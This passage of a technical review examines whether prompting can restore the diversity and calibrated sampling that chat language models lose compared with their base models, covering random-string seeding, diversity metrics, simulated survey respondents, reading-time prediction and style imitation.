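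None of the eight one-draw prompts came close to working. Examples hardly helped, although in Gupta and colleagues' study, coin flips in the prompt moved smaller models' probabilities towards the right values. The best single result was a TV of 0.11, from step-by-step reasoning on the fair coin. The warning about mode collapse lowered TV to 0.125 on the 70/30 choice but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on one of the five-way choices.

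GPT-4o took the stated odds into account. With A at 70 percent and B at 30, it answered A in all 200 calls, and when the researchers swapped the odds, it answered B in all 200. It seems to have used the odds as a clue to the right answer. Stating the 70/30 odds made it more likely to answer A than it was without them.

In the sampling procedure, the model had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but the numbers it picked weren't random enough. They were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

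The two successful prompts avoid separate draws. With one, GPT-4o wrote lists of 20 and put the options in almost the same order in every list. For the uniform five-way choice, its ten lists contained each option exactly 40 times, giving a TV of zero. A perfect sampler would produce equal counts less than once in 25,000 attempts, so here a score below the noise floor is evidence against random drawing. With the other prompt, the model wrote down probabilities that were already in its instructions, and a random number generator drew the samples from them.

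Newer models vary a good deal. With the plain request, GPT-5.4 had an average TV of 0.29, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average of 0.47. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers. All five additional models handled lists well, but the researchers tested the other one-draw prompts only on GPT-4o.

### Having the model write a random string

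A one-draw prompt can do much better if the model produces its randomness in small pieces. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. The model chooses its own method, often adding up the characters' numeric codes and taking the remainder after dividing by some number.

For the 70/30 coin, a remainder of 0 to 6 after dividing by 10 could mean heads, and a remainder of 7 to 9 could mean tails. The string "kQ7", which is shorter than a useful one would be, has the codes 107, 81 and 55. They add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the answer is heads.

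Adding the codes of many characters evens out their biases. If each character independently has an odd code 80 percent of the time, the sum of ten codes is odd 49.7 percent of the time. Real characters in a model's string aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a suitable calculation can still give nearly uniform results if the string is long enough and no character is too predictable from the ones before it.

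They tested five models on a coin with 30 percent heads, using ten sets of 100 answers. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, multiplied by 1,000.

| | Plain request | Random string first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |

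GPT-4o scored 117.3, the same as a model that always answers tails would, while a pseudo-random number generator scored 1.9. With the string, GPT-4o's share of heads was typically off by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a perfect sampler. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were about as accurate as the generator.

So the word "cannot" in the title of Jang and colleagues' paper is too strong, even for GPT-4o. Their sampling procedure depended on one number that the model chose directly, whereas the string spreads the choice over many characters. Their standard setup also limited replies to 50 tokens, which left little room for arithmetic.

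On DeepSeek-R1, the string also worked better than raising the temperature or providing up to 50 example draws. Paraphrasing the request and shuffling the options worked almost as well for uniform targets, but not for uneven ones. Supplying a random string from outside helped too. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that powerful models can turn a given random seed into draws from a target distribution but are bad at drawing from it directly.

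The method also helps somewhat when a question has no fixed set of options. In sets of eight answers to open-ended questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.2 distinct answers with the string and 4.7 with an ordinary request for variety. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.6.

Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong. A larger model can take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings back the original bias if the strings it generates tend to start with the same character. The study didn't include base models, so we can't tell how much of the gap between chat and base models the method closes. The draws may be better than a base model's, but the chat model calculates them, while a base model's come directly from its next-token probabilities.

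### A smaller model and harder distributions

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found much less improvement from prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the noise floor. For five of six common types of distribution, the model correctly named the type and its parameters at least 90 percent of the time, but its draws were still far off.

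Some of these errors are the reverse of mode collapse. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68 percent. A prompt that made its answers more varied would not help here, because nearly all of them should be tails.

The main comparison used 100 targets from five other types of distribution, with a median excess TV of 0.589 for the untrained model.

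| Method | Share of excess TV removed |
|---|---|
| Allowing only valid answers | −2% |
| Random string placed before the prompt | 7% |
| Verbalized sampling, best case | 12% |
| One temperature for all targets | 13% |
| A separate temperature for each target | 19% |
| Training | 36% |

The best method without training was adjusting the temperature, a decoding setting rather than a prompt, and it removed only 19 percent of the error. The researchers chose each temperature by checking the results against the target, so 19 percent is close to the most that this method could achieve.

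A constant string worked just as well as the random one, so the randomness didn't help. But this isn't a test of Misaki and Akiba's method, because the software put the string in front of the prompt, and the model didn't write it or calculate with it. The model is also much smaller than those for which they found the method reliable.

Verbalized sampling failed because the stated probabilities were wrong, with a median TV of 0.71. GPT-4o's stated probabilities were nearly perfect in the earlier test, but there it could copy them from the prompt, while here the model usually had to work them out. For example, one prompt describes rolling three four-sided dice and keeping the highest number. A model can repeat that description without calculating that the result should be 4 about 58 percent of the time. A model's ability to name a distribution is therefore weak evidence that it could state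 all of the distribution's probabilities.

To train the model, the researchers had it answer each prompt 64 times and rewarded answers that were rarer in the group than the target distribution called for. Each answer's reward was twice its target probability minus twice its share of the other 63 answers. If the target is 70 percent heads and 90 percent of the other answers are heads, another heads gets −0.4 and a tails gets +0.4. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the model improved on types of distribution it had not trained on, while its scores on two general tests stayed about the same. The remaining error was large, and the study doesn't compare the result with a base model.

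### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. They usually describe a person in the prompt, ask a question, and repeat this with many different descriptions. The pooled answers are meant to match those of a real population.

Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. They first prompted it with 100 descriptions of people, each giving race, sex, age, education, income and party, and pooled the answers. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the real ones. When they instead asked GPT-4o once per question for the distribution of answers in the population, TV fell to 0.22. Matching the descriptions to the people who had actually answered each question didn't bring the pooled answers closer to the real ones.

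In a separate check, the researchers ran 100 combinations of a description and a question 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. A real person might also be consistent, but each description fits many people, who wouldn't all agree.

The prompts in this test didn't state the target distribution, so the remaining error of 0.22 includes errors in estimating public opinion as well as any error in stating the estimates. The test also didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show that asking for a distribution restores a lost skill.

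Some simulations need an answer from each person rather than a single distribution. For these, the researchers randomly varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description from call to call. This lowered TV from 0.46 to 0.36, a 21 percent reduction, at no extra cost. In a smaller test on 13 questions, changing either the order or the wording alone gave somewhat more than half of the improvement, and changing both gave nearly all of it. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had little effect.

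Much of the new randomness comes from the software that picks the prompt, and the model may still give a nearly fixed answer to each version. Almost any added spread would reduce TV when the original answers are so concentrated, but the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also matched the real differences more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. On questions with only two options, however, the method made the match worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising its TV from 0.150 to 0.222.

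### Leaving the draw to code

If the probabilities are known, ordinary code can flip the 70/30 coin:

```
answer = "heads" if random.random() < 0.7 else "tails"
```

Running this line 200 times gives 200 independent draws. If the probabilities aren't known, a program can prompt the model for them once and then draw from its answer. The draws will reliably follow the stated probabilities, but they will be only as accurate as those probabilities.

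Code can't help in this way if each answer must come from the model in a separate conversation, with no code tool and no software to pass in a result. Someone testing 200 copies of a customer-service chatbot would be in this position. One central program could produce the right mix of answers, but the test measures what each chatbot says by itself. A prompt to write a random string still works if the model is capable enough and has room to write before answering.

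Stating a distribution is harder for conversations with several turns. A simulated donor's chance of giving money, for example, depends on what the other person has just said, so nobody can write it down in advance. Software could ask the model for new probabilities at each turn and draw from them, much as Zhang and colleagues did with whole replies, but the model would have to judge the odds correctly each time. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) reports that even with programming tools, models had trouble drawing from distributions that the prompt only implied.

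Drawing each answer separately can also produce simulated people whose answers don't fit together. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes and half supports more public spending, and mostly the same people support both. Two independent draws would get both totals right, but a quarter of the simulated people would support higher taxes and not more spending. To avoid this, the model would have to state the probability of each combination of answers, and ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations.

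## Measuring whether prompted diversity matches the base model's

When a model simulates flips of a weighted coin, researchers can check the results against the coin's known probabilities. For jokes, poems and stories, the target is whatever the base model would have written, which researchers know only from samples.

A prompted chat model matches the base model if it produces usable text about as often or more often, its usable outputs are as varied, and they cover similar content. A single diversity score measures at most the second of these conditions.

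### Testing the base model against itself

Two sets of samples from the same model rarely score identically, so the researcher first draws two separate sets from the base model, with the same prompts and settings, and calculates every measure on both. The difference between their scores shows how much variation comes from chance. The researcher then draws a set of the same size from the prompted chat model and checks whether it differs from the base sets by more than they differ from each other.

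Failing to find a difference does not prove that the models are equally diverse, because a small study can miss large differences. Suppose the base model has a diversity score of 0.60 and the prompted chat model 0.55, with a margin of error of 0.08 on the difference. Chance could explain the gap, but the true loss could be as large as 0.13. To claim a match, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, such as 0.03, and collect enough samples to rule out anything larger.

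The results should also include the chat model's score without the recovery prompt and the base model's score with it.

### Six measures and what each one misses

The most common measure is mean pairwise embedding distance. Software turns each output into an embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the cosine distance over all pairs of $n$ outputs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr).$$

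Studies scale cosine distance differently. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) halves each distance because it can be as high as 2, while Springer and colleagues do not halve it. The same outputs could score 0.6 in one study and 0.3 in the other, even with the same embedding model. The 2024 paper warns that noisy or irrelevant text can raise the score.

An average over pairs can also hide repetition. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains chat models to give more varied answers, instead rewards each output for its distance from the most similar other output, so one very unusual output can't make up for several near-duplicates. This measure depends more on the number of outputs, because each output is more likely to have a close neighbour in a larger set.

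The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different outputs. *The Vendi Score* (2022), the paper that introduced it, starts from the similarity between every pair of outputs. If $K$ is the table of these similarities, with 1 for identical outputs, and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$V = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The user chooses how to measure similarity, so the score can reflect wording, meaning or something else, but scores based on different choices aren't comparable. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores,

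$$V_q = \Bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)},$$

in which a small $q$ gives more weight to rare outputs and a large one gives more weight to common ones. That paper recommends a $q$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, an infinite $q$ for detecting duplicates, and a separate measure of quality alongside both.

A third approach is to label each output, for example by a story's location, and calculate the entropy of the labels. If a share $p_c$ of the outputs has label $c$,

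$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of equally common labels. The result depends on the labels, since "fantasy" can cover very different stories. Averaging over several attributes, as Springer and colleagues do, also misses how the attributes combine. If every desert story is about a merchant and every island story is about a pirate, the average is the same as if merchants and pirates appeared equally often in both places.

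Coverage applies to questions with a known set of valid answers $V$. It is the share of those answers that the model gives at least once:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of different valid answers given}}{|V|}.$$

Coverage ignores how often each answer appears, so a model that names California 951 times and each other state once has perfect coverage. It also depends on the number of answers. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of list prompts, moving the request from the user's message to a system message lowered Llama 8B's coverage by about 17 points after 50 answers, but by only about 1 point after 1,000.

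Sampling too few answers can hide a large difference in diversity. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers, and its chat version any of 100. In 30 draws, the base model would give about 29.6 different answers and the chat model about 26. In 300 draws, they would give about 259 and 95.

Divergence from a reference distribution compares the content directly. With total variation distance (TV), the score is

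$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - b_c|,$$

where $p_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of label $c$ in the chat model's and the base model's outputs. If the base model tells jokes about five topics equally often, and the chat model does the same with five other topics, their entropies are equal but TV is 1. The drawback is that TV needs a lot of data. Two sets of 100 answers from the same model would differ by about 0.30 on average if it chose equally among 30 labels. For text that is hard to label, a researcher could use MAUVE, with the base model's outputs in place of the human ones.

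People can also rate how similar two outputs are, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the score is the average over pairs. They may notice that two stories share a plot even if the wording differs. But ratings are expensive, raters may disagree, and someone who reads two jokes at a time won't notice that one of them appears six times in a set of 30. Showing raters whole sets would address the last problem.

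### Five jokes, six times each

The invented case of a chat model that returns the same five jokes in six separate calls shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose the base model writes 30 different jokes, and the cosine distance between any two different jokes is 0.6. The chat model's mean pairwise distance is then

$$\frac{360 \times 0.6}{435} \approx 0.50,$$

because 360 of its 435 pairs still consist of two different jokes. The table adds the other measures for the same two sets, with cosine similarity as the input for the Vendi scores.

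| | Chat model: five jokes, six times each | Base model: 30 different jokes | Chat score as share of base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Mean distance to most similar joke | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Vendi score | 3.9 | 13.9 | 28% |
| Vendi score, $q = 0.1$ | 4.9 | 28.7 | 17% |
| Vendi score, infinite $q$ | 1.9 | 2.4 | 81% |
| Entropy, one label per joke | 1.61 | 3.40 | 47% |
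| Effective number of labels | 5 | 30 | 17% |

The Vendi score with $q = 0.1$ is close to the actual number of jokes in both sets. The score with infinite $q$, which is recommended for detecting duplicates, hardly distinguishes the two sets. It depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which here mostly reflects the similarity shared by all the jokes. A different similarity measure might separate the sets more clearly.

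Answers in one list are not independent draws, which can be seen by comparing pairs from the same call with pairs from different calls. In the example, the average distance within a call is 0.60, because all five jokes differ. Between calls, one pair in five is identical, so the average is 0.48. If 30 separate draws from a base model were divided into groups of five, the average distances within and between groups would differ only by chance.

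A stricter test keeps one randomly chosen answer from each call. It needs one call per answer, but it shows whether the prompt makes the model vary between conversations. The margin of error should also reflect the number of calls, because six nearly identical lists contain much less information than 30 independent jokes.

### Share retained and share of the gap closed

Even with a good measure, the same result can sound better or worse depending on how the researcher reports it. In Zhang and colleagues' poem experiment with Tulu 3, verbalized sampling raised the diversity score from 10.8 to about 30.3 percent, against 45.4 percent for the base model. The share retained is

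$$\frac{30.3}{45.4} \approx 67\%,$$

while the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{30.3 - 10.8}{45.4 - 10.8} = \frac{19.5}{34.6} \approx 56\%.$$

The share retained is higher because it includes variety that the chat model had without the prompt. If $r_0$ is the plain chat score divided by the base score, then

$$\text{share retained} = r_0 + (1 - r_0) \times \text{share of the gap closed}.$$

Here $r_0$ is 24 percent, so the share retained would be 24 percent even if a prompt had no effect. The share of the gap closed is therefore the better measure of what a prompt recovered. The share retained shows how close the prompted model comes to its base model.

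Both shares also depend on the scale of the score. Springer and colleagues' scores are entropies. Their largest model scored 6.88 after ordinary SFT, which is 80 percent of its base version's 8.56. If the entropies are in bits, they correspond to about 118 and 377 equally common labels, so the model kept only 31 percent of the effective number of labels. Their special training method raised the score to 8.30, which closed 85 percent of the gap in entropy but 76 percent of the gap in the effective number of labels. Both scales are valid, but results on one aren't comparable with results on the other.

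### Counting only usable outputs

Base models write more text that is off topic, broken or nonsensical, and most diversity measures reward it. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts only outputs that pass a test of quality. Their simplest version divides the number of different valid outputs by the number of attempts $K$:

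$$\text{Div} = \frac{\text{number of different valid outputs}}{K}.$$

The experiments used base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families and chat models built on them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the 108 programming tasks described an input and let the model decide what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without an error and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs, even if their code differed. GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts.

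The chat models often looked less varied on measures that ignored quality, particularly after reinforcement learning. But models with preference training scored higher on effective diversity, which accounts for quality, than both base models and models with only SFT, in programming and in stories. Shypula and colleagues also compared only the valid programs and found that those from models with preference training were less varied. These models still had higher effective diversity in programming because many more of their programs were valid.

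Both results can be true. Suppose a base model makes 30 attempts and produces six usable outputs, all different. Its chat version also makes 30 attempts and produces 27 usable outputs of nine kinds, three of each. The chat model produces more kinds of usable output per attempt, with nine against the base model's six. But six of its usable outputs chosen at random would include only about 4.9 kinds on average, compared with six for the base model.

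The score per attempt matters when the goal is to get many good ideas from a fixed number of attempts. But that score can rise just because fewer attempts fail, so testing whether a prompt has recovered the base model's variety requires comparing equal numbers of usable outputs. Karouzos and colleagues' results for correct answers show the same distinction, since part of the lost variety was mistakes.

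A second formula in the paper compares outputs in pairs. As written for programs, it gives a pair a distance of 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and do the same thing, and 1 otherwise, so a valid program and a broken one count as different. Ten copies of one working program would score 0, but if five of them broke, the score would rise to 0.56. This would usually favour models that fail some of the time, so it is unlikely to explain the chat models' advantage. The formula for stories avoids the problem by multiplying each pair's difference by both quality scores.

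*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a training method that normally rewards a response for being different only if it also passes a quality test. A version trained on diversity alone got the best diversity scores of all the versions compared, but the lowest accuracy. The method also needed separate penalties for long answers and for switching languages, both of which can raise a diversity score without adding ideas. Trying fifty prompts and keeping the one with the highest diversity score also selects for diversity alone, so the chosen prompt may produce bad text.

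The same paper includes a test of Misaki and Akiba's random-string prompt on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. Averaged over four sets of open-ended tasks, embedding distance rose from 0.174 to 0.230 and a Vendi score rose from 2.10 to 2.34. A third measure, from a classifier trained to judge whether two answers differ, fell slightly, from 0.438 to 0.429. On one of the four sets, NoveltyBench, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 0.46. A drop this large suggests a fault, such as leftover text from the string procedure, though it might have another cause. Reporting only embedding distance would have hidden both declines and made the prompt look successful.

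Differences in length can also distort the comparison, because longer stories have more room for varied wording and answers in lists tend to be shorter than answers written one at a time. Cutting every output to the same length helps, as long as enough text remains to judge.

### Prompted chat models beside their base models

Springer and colleagues' experiment with stories is one of the few that directly compare prompted chat models with their base models. They prompted the chat models to brainstorm or to write lists of 2, 8 or 32 stories, but neither method brought the entropy of the story labels close to that of the base models. Lists helped most, and with lists the Llama chat models' stories were about equally varied at every size.

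For lists, the researchers pooled the stories from all the replies before calculating entropy. This is a reasonable way to estimate how varied a randomly chosen story would be, and unlike mean pairwise distance, it would give a low score to a model that repeated the same list. But the label scores include every story regardless of quality, and the paper describes many base-model outputs as poor or off topic, so bad stories may account for some of the gap. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of acceptable stories would show how much.

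The default limit of 512 new tokens per reply may also have affected the lists. If it applied to requests for 32 stories, each story could average only 16 tokens, which is hardly enough to establish a location and a main character.

The experiment did not include verbalized sampling. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* did, but compared it with chat models that had some base-model layers put back, a method called Selective Layer Restoration. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the researchers restored layers 12 to 17. To choose the block for each model, they asked for random digits and letters and picked the block that gave the most even answers without losing more than a tenth of the probability on valid answers.

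They then asked 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and collected 128 answers to each. With verbalized sampling, the answers came in 32 lists of four. The table converts the average entropy of the correct answers into an effective number of answers, assuming natural logarithms.

| | Usual prompt | Verbalized sampling | Restored layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
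| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Adding layer restoration to verbalized sampling doubled the effective number of answers for Llama and raised it by about half for Gemma and about a fifth for Qwen. Accuracy fell by 3 points for Llama and about 1 point for the others. Disturbing the model probably doesn't explain all of the extra variety, because restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network made almost no difference.

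Verbalized sampling's scores also look less impressive next to a simple baseline. A model that wrote the same four correct answers in all 32 lists would have an effective number of 4. Gemma's 5.2 is not much higher, so it may have been repeating nearly the same list, like the chat model with five jokes. Its coverage was only 19 percent, and rose to 36 percent with restored layers and the same prompt.

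These results don't show how much of the gap to the base model either method closed, because the tables contain no scores for the base models. A model with some layers from each version could produce more varied output than either version. The paper's creative-writing results are less reliable, because Qwen's diversity scores in its table are the same for poems and stories under each of the three methods, probably due to a copying error.

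### Good continuations with low probability

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested no recovery prompts, but their work helps explain why usable variety is hard to get from a chat model. They measure validity and diversity separately. Validity is the total probability of valid answers. Diversity is

$$\frac{e^{H}}{|V|},$$

where $H$ is the entropy among valid answers only and $|V|$ is the number of valid answers. It reaches 1 when the model gives all of them equally often.

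The right target for recovery is the base model's own diversity, which may be below 1. For example, a base model trained on ordinary text may name California more often than Delaware. A chat model that named all 50 states equally often would have a diversity of 1, and would then be more varied than its base model.

The researchers tested which tokens could validly continue a story by forcing a model to use a particular token, letting it finish, and having a judge model score the result. Good choices were scattered far down the model's ranking. After the opening "In", the 208th-ranked token produced the misspelling "Ineeded", while the 507th produced "Inebriated" and a story with a perfect score. The 35,007th-ranked token, "Darth", also led to a perfect score. A rule that keeps only the most likely tokens would have to exclude good openings or let in bad ones.

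One test restricted the first two steps to tokens that had led to valid text. The mean embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.25 without a filter and 0.33 with the best ordinary cutoff. The paper attributes the gain to the poor ranking of valid tokens. But its appendix describes choosing uniformly among 1,000 valid first tokens, so some of the gain may come from evening out their probabilities.

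Either way, changing the first word or two made the text noticeably more varied. This suggests that prompting, for example with a prefill, can still recover some of the missing variety, as long as the variety doesn't come only from the prefills themselves.

A chat model can lack diversity even when it ranks tokens correctly. When asked for a random US state, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B ranked valid tokens above invalid ones at each step but did not spread probability evenly among the valid ones.

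Small losses at each step also multiply. If a text involves 20 independent choices and the model keeps 90 percent of the effective options at each, it keeps about 12 percent of the possible texts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified model in which probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. When two words are valid, such a model can give the third-ranked word almost no probability only by putting nearly all of it on the first. With $m$ such choices, diversity is at most about $2^{-m}$, or 0.1 percent for ten choices. Longer texts will usually score lower on this measure even if nothing else changes, which is another reason to compare texts of similar length.

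The paper also compares methods over a range of temperatures and reports the highest diversity each one reaches while keeping validity at 0.8 or above. This would work well for recovery prompts, because one prompt may look better than another at temperature 1 only because more of its outputs stay valid at that temperature. Plotting diversity against validity for each prompt and for the base model would show whether the advantage holds at equal validity.

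Validity scores from a judge model need checking. In this study, the judge's ratings matched human ratings of valid and invalid text about 81 percent of the time. With an error in about one case in five, a filter based on these scores could remove the good but unusual outputs that a recovery prompt is meant to bring back.

### A checklist for claiming a match

1. Use the base model that the chat model came from, give it a prompt that suits it, and confirm that it is more varied than the plainly prompted chat model.
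2. Choose the recovery prompt on one set of cases and test it on another. Before testing, fix the measures, the quality bar and the largest loss that would still count as a match.
3. Keep the number and length of outputs the same for both models, and compare them at several temperatures.
4. Report how many outputs each model produced and how many were usable. If a model judged them, check a sample by hand, especially the unusual ones it rejected.
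5. Compare equal numbers of usable outputs, and give the score per attempt separately.
6. Use at least one measure that drops when outputs repeat, such as label entropy, along with any average distance.
7. For list prompts, report distances within and between calls, and the score that identical lists would get. To claim that the model draws independently, test one answer per call.
8. Compare the content with the base model's, and use the difference between two base-model sets as the standard.
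9. Give the raw scores with their margins of error, the share retained and the share of the gap closed.
10. Claim a match only for the tasks tested, and only if usable outputs, variety and content all fall within the limits set in advance. Otherwise, state the partial result, such as "closed 56 percent of the gap in embedding distance on poems".

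## Skills that prompting has not been shown to restore

A base model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it might predict what people write, read or say better than its chat version does. Researchers have tried much harder to recover some of these skills with prompts than others.

| Skill | Prompts tried on chat models | Did base models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reading times | Nine, plus requests to rank words | Only on some measures |
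| Continuing a text in its author's style | One | Yes |
| Playing the user in a conversation | One, chosen from several variants | Only as a starting point for training |
| Predicting arbitrary text | None | Yes |

### Predicting how long people look at a word

People usually spend longer on words that are hard to predict. In "She spread butter on her laptop", the last word would slow most readers down, while "toast" would not. Surprisal expresses this as a number, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a word after the words before it:

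$$h(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{earlier words}).$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

To test a model, researchers first predict reading times from simpler facts, such as each word's length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal for each word, which is higher when the model gave the word a lower probability, and measure how much the predictions improve. A larger improvement means the model's surprisal is a better guide to which words slow people down.

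Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, ran this test on 26 models, seven of them chat models. They used reading times from the Dundee Corpus, collected by eye tracking, and from Natural Stories, in which readers set their own pace. They also tested Shannon entropy and Rényi entropy, two measures of how uncertain a model is before it sees the next word. The version of Rényi entropy they used gives more weight to unlikely words than Shannon entropy does.

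Five of the chat models, from the Llama 2 and Falcon families, have open base versions. Across the two collections and three measures, the chat models did better than their base versions in 15 of the 30 comparisons and worse in the rest, so there was often no loss for a prompt to repair. On surprisal alone, the chat models did better in eight out of ten comparisons.

Among base models, those that predict text less accurately tend to fit reading times better. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) describes earlier work in which larger models predicted rare words too well to resemble human readers. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) similarly reports a better fit from models that behave like n-gram models, which predict from short word sequences. Chat models mostly predict these texts less accurately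 than their base versions, so by this trend they should fit reading times better. But 32 of their 34 results fell below the trend for base models, which is the case against chat models here. Because these results come from only seven models and two collections, they are much weaker evidence than 34 independent tests would be.

### Nine prompts for reading times

Kuribayashi and colleagues then put nine instructions before the text. In three they asked for simple, careful or complex grammar, and in another three they did the same for vocabulary. In two they asked for human-like predictions and mentioned that people make careless grammatical errors. In the last they just asked the model to complete the sentence. The instructions clearly affected the models. For example, the smallest Llama 2 chat model averaged 12 words per sentence when asked for simple grammar and 44 when asked for complex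 grammar.

The next table averages the scores for the three sizes of Llama 2. The prompt in the last column explains that the researchers want to reproduce human reading times. Higher scores are better.

| | Base model | Chat model, no prompt | Chat model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, Dundee | 9.33 | 8.92 | 8.90 |
| Surprisal, Natural Stories | 5.45 | 6.20 | 4.76 |
| Shannon entropy, Dundee | 7.25 | 5.13 | 6.53 |
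| Shannon entropy, Natural Stories | 2.43 | 2.05 | 2.64 |
| Rényi entropy, Dundee | 12.56 | 11.56 | 13.11 |
| Rényi entropy, Natural Stories | 8.66 | 7.73 | 9.43 |

On surprisal, the prompt closed none of the chat models' small gap on Dundee and made them worse on Natural Stories, where they had been ahead of their base models. None of the other eight prompts closed the Dundee gap either. On entropy, however, the prompted chat models closed 66 percent of the gap in one case and did better than their base models in the other three.

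The paper's conclusion is more negative because it compares the prompted models with small base models such as the smallest GPT-2. None of the prompted models beat the smallest GPT-2, but neither did Llama 2's base versions, so this is too high a standard for recovery. A second comparison gives stronger evidence, with 448 of 468 results with prompts falling below the trend for base models. A prompt that makes a model predict text less accurately may improve its fit to reading times without restoring anything, which could explain some of the gains in entropy. The base models also never received the prompts, which might have helped them too.

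Models did badly when asked directly how much effort words take to read. After three solved examples, each model ranked the words in a sentence by reading effort. These rankings correlated with real reading times at −0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal from the same models. When asked to rank words by probability instead, the models gave rankings that only weakly matched their own surprisal. As with weighted coins, the probabilities a model states can be quite different from the ones it uses.

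All of these chat models date from 2023 or earlier. Repeating the test on newer models requires their word probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 at the time.

### Continuing a text in its author's style

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the result with the next 500 words of the original. The texts included academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech and scripts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. After removing refusals and unusable answers, they had 8,290 texts with a continuation from every model.

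To describe style, the researchers counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary from linguist Douglas Biber's list. The Llama base models used most of the important features at close to human rates, while the chat models wrote denser prose with more nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It also used nominalizations, which are nouns such as "development" that come from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often.

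Word choice changed too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its continuations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model used "unease" at 63 times the human rate. The base models' most overused words mostly came from repetition loops, such as one document that repeated "Deborah" 308 times.

A simple classifier could tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Classifiers typically reached 93 to 98 percent on the chat models' texts. A more flexible classifier, which could combine features, did much better than 75 percent on the base models. So the base models were closer to human style than the chat models, but they didn't fully match it.

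The prompt was unusually helpful because it gave the chat models a long sample of the target style and explicitly asked them to match it. The remaining gap is therefore more convincing than one found after a bare request for a story. But this was only one prompt, and some of the difference came from the models' commentary. The smaller Llama chat model used the word "continuation" at 52 times the human rate, partly because it sometimes began its replies by announcing a continuation. Removing the chat template might have narrowed the gap, since doing so in *Mind the Gap* made chat models' stories more like human ones.

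A fair test would also account for how much a person's style varies within a text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* does this by dividing the difference between a model's text and a person's by the normal variation between two consecutive passages from the same person. It also counts output that is much more uniform than human writing as a failure, even if the average is right.

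More recent studies suggest that instructions about style still have limited effect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked to make only minimal edits to essays increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. People revising their essays typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5 percent. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, but each model's reviews still formed a recognizable group. Both studies compare models with people, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from post-training.

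### Playing the user

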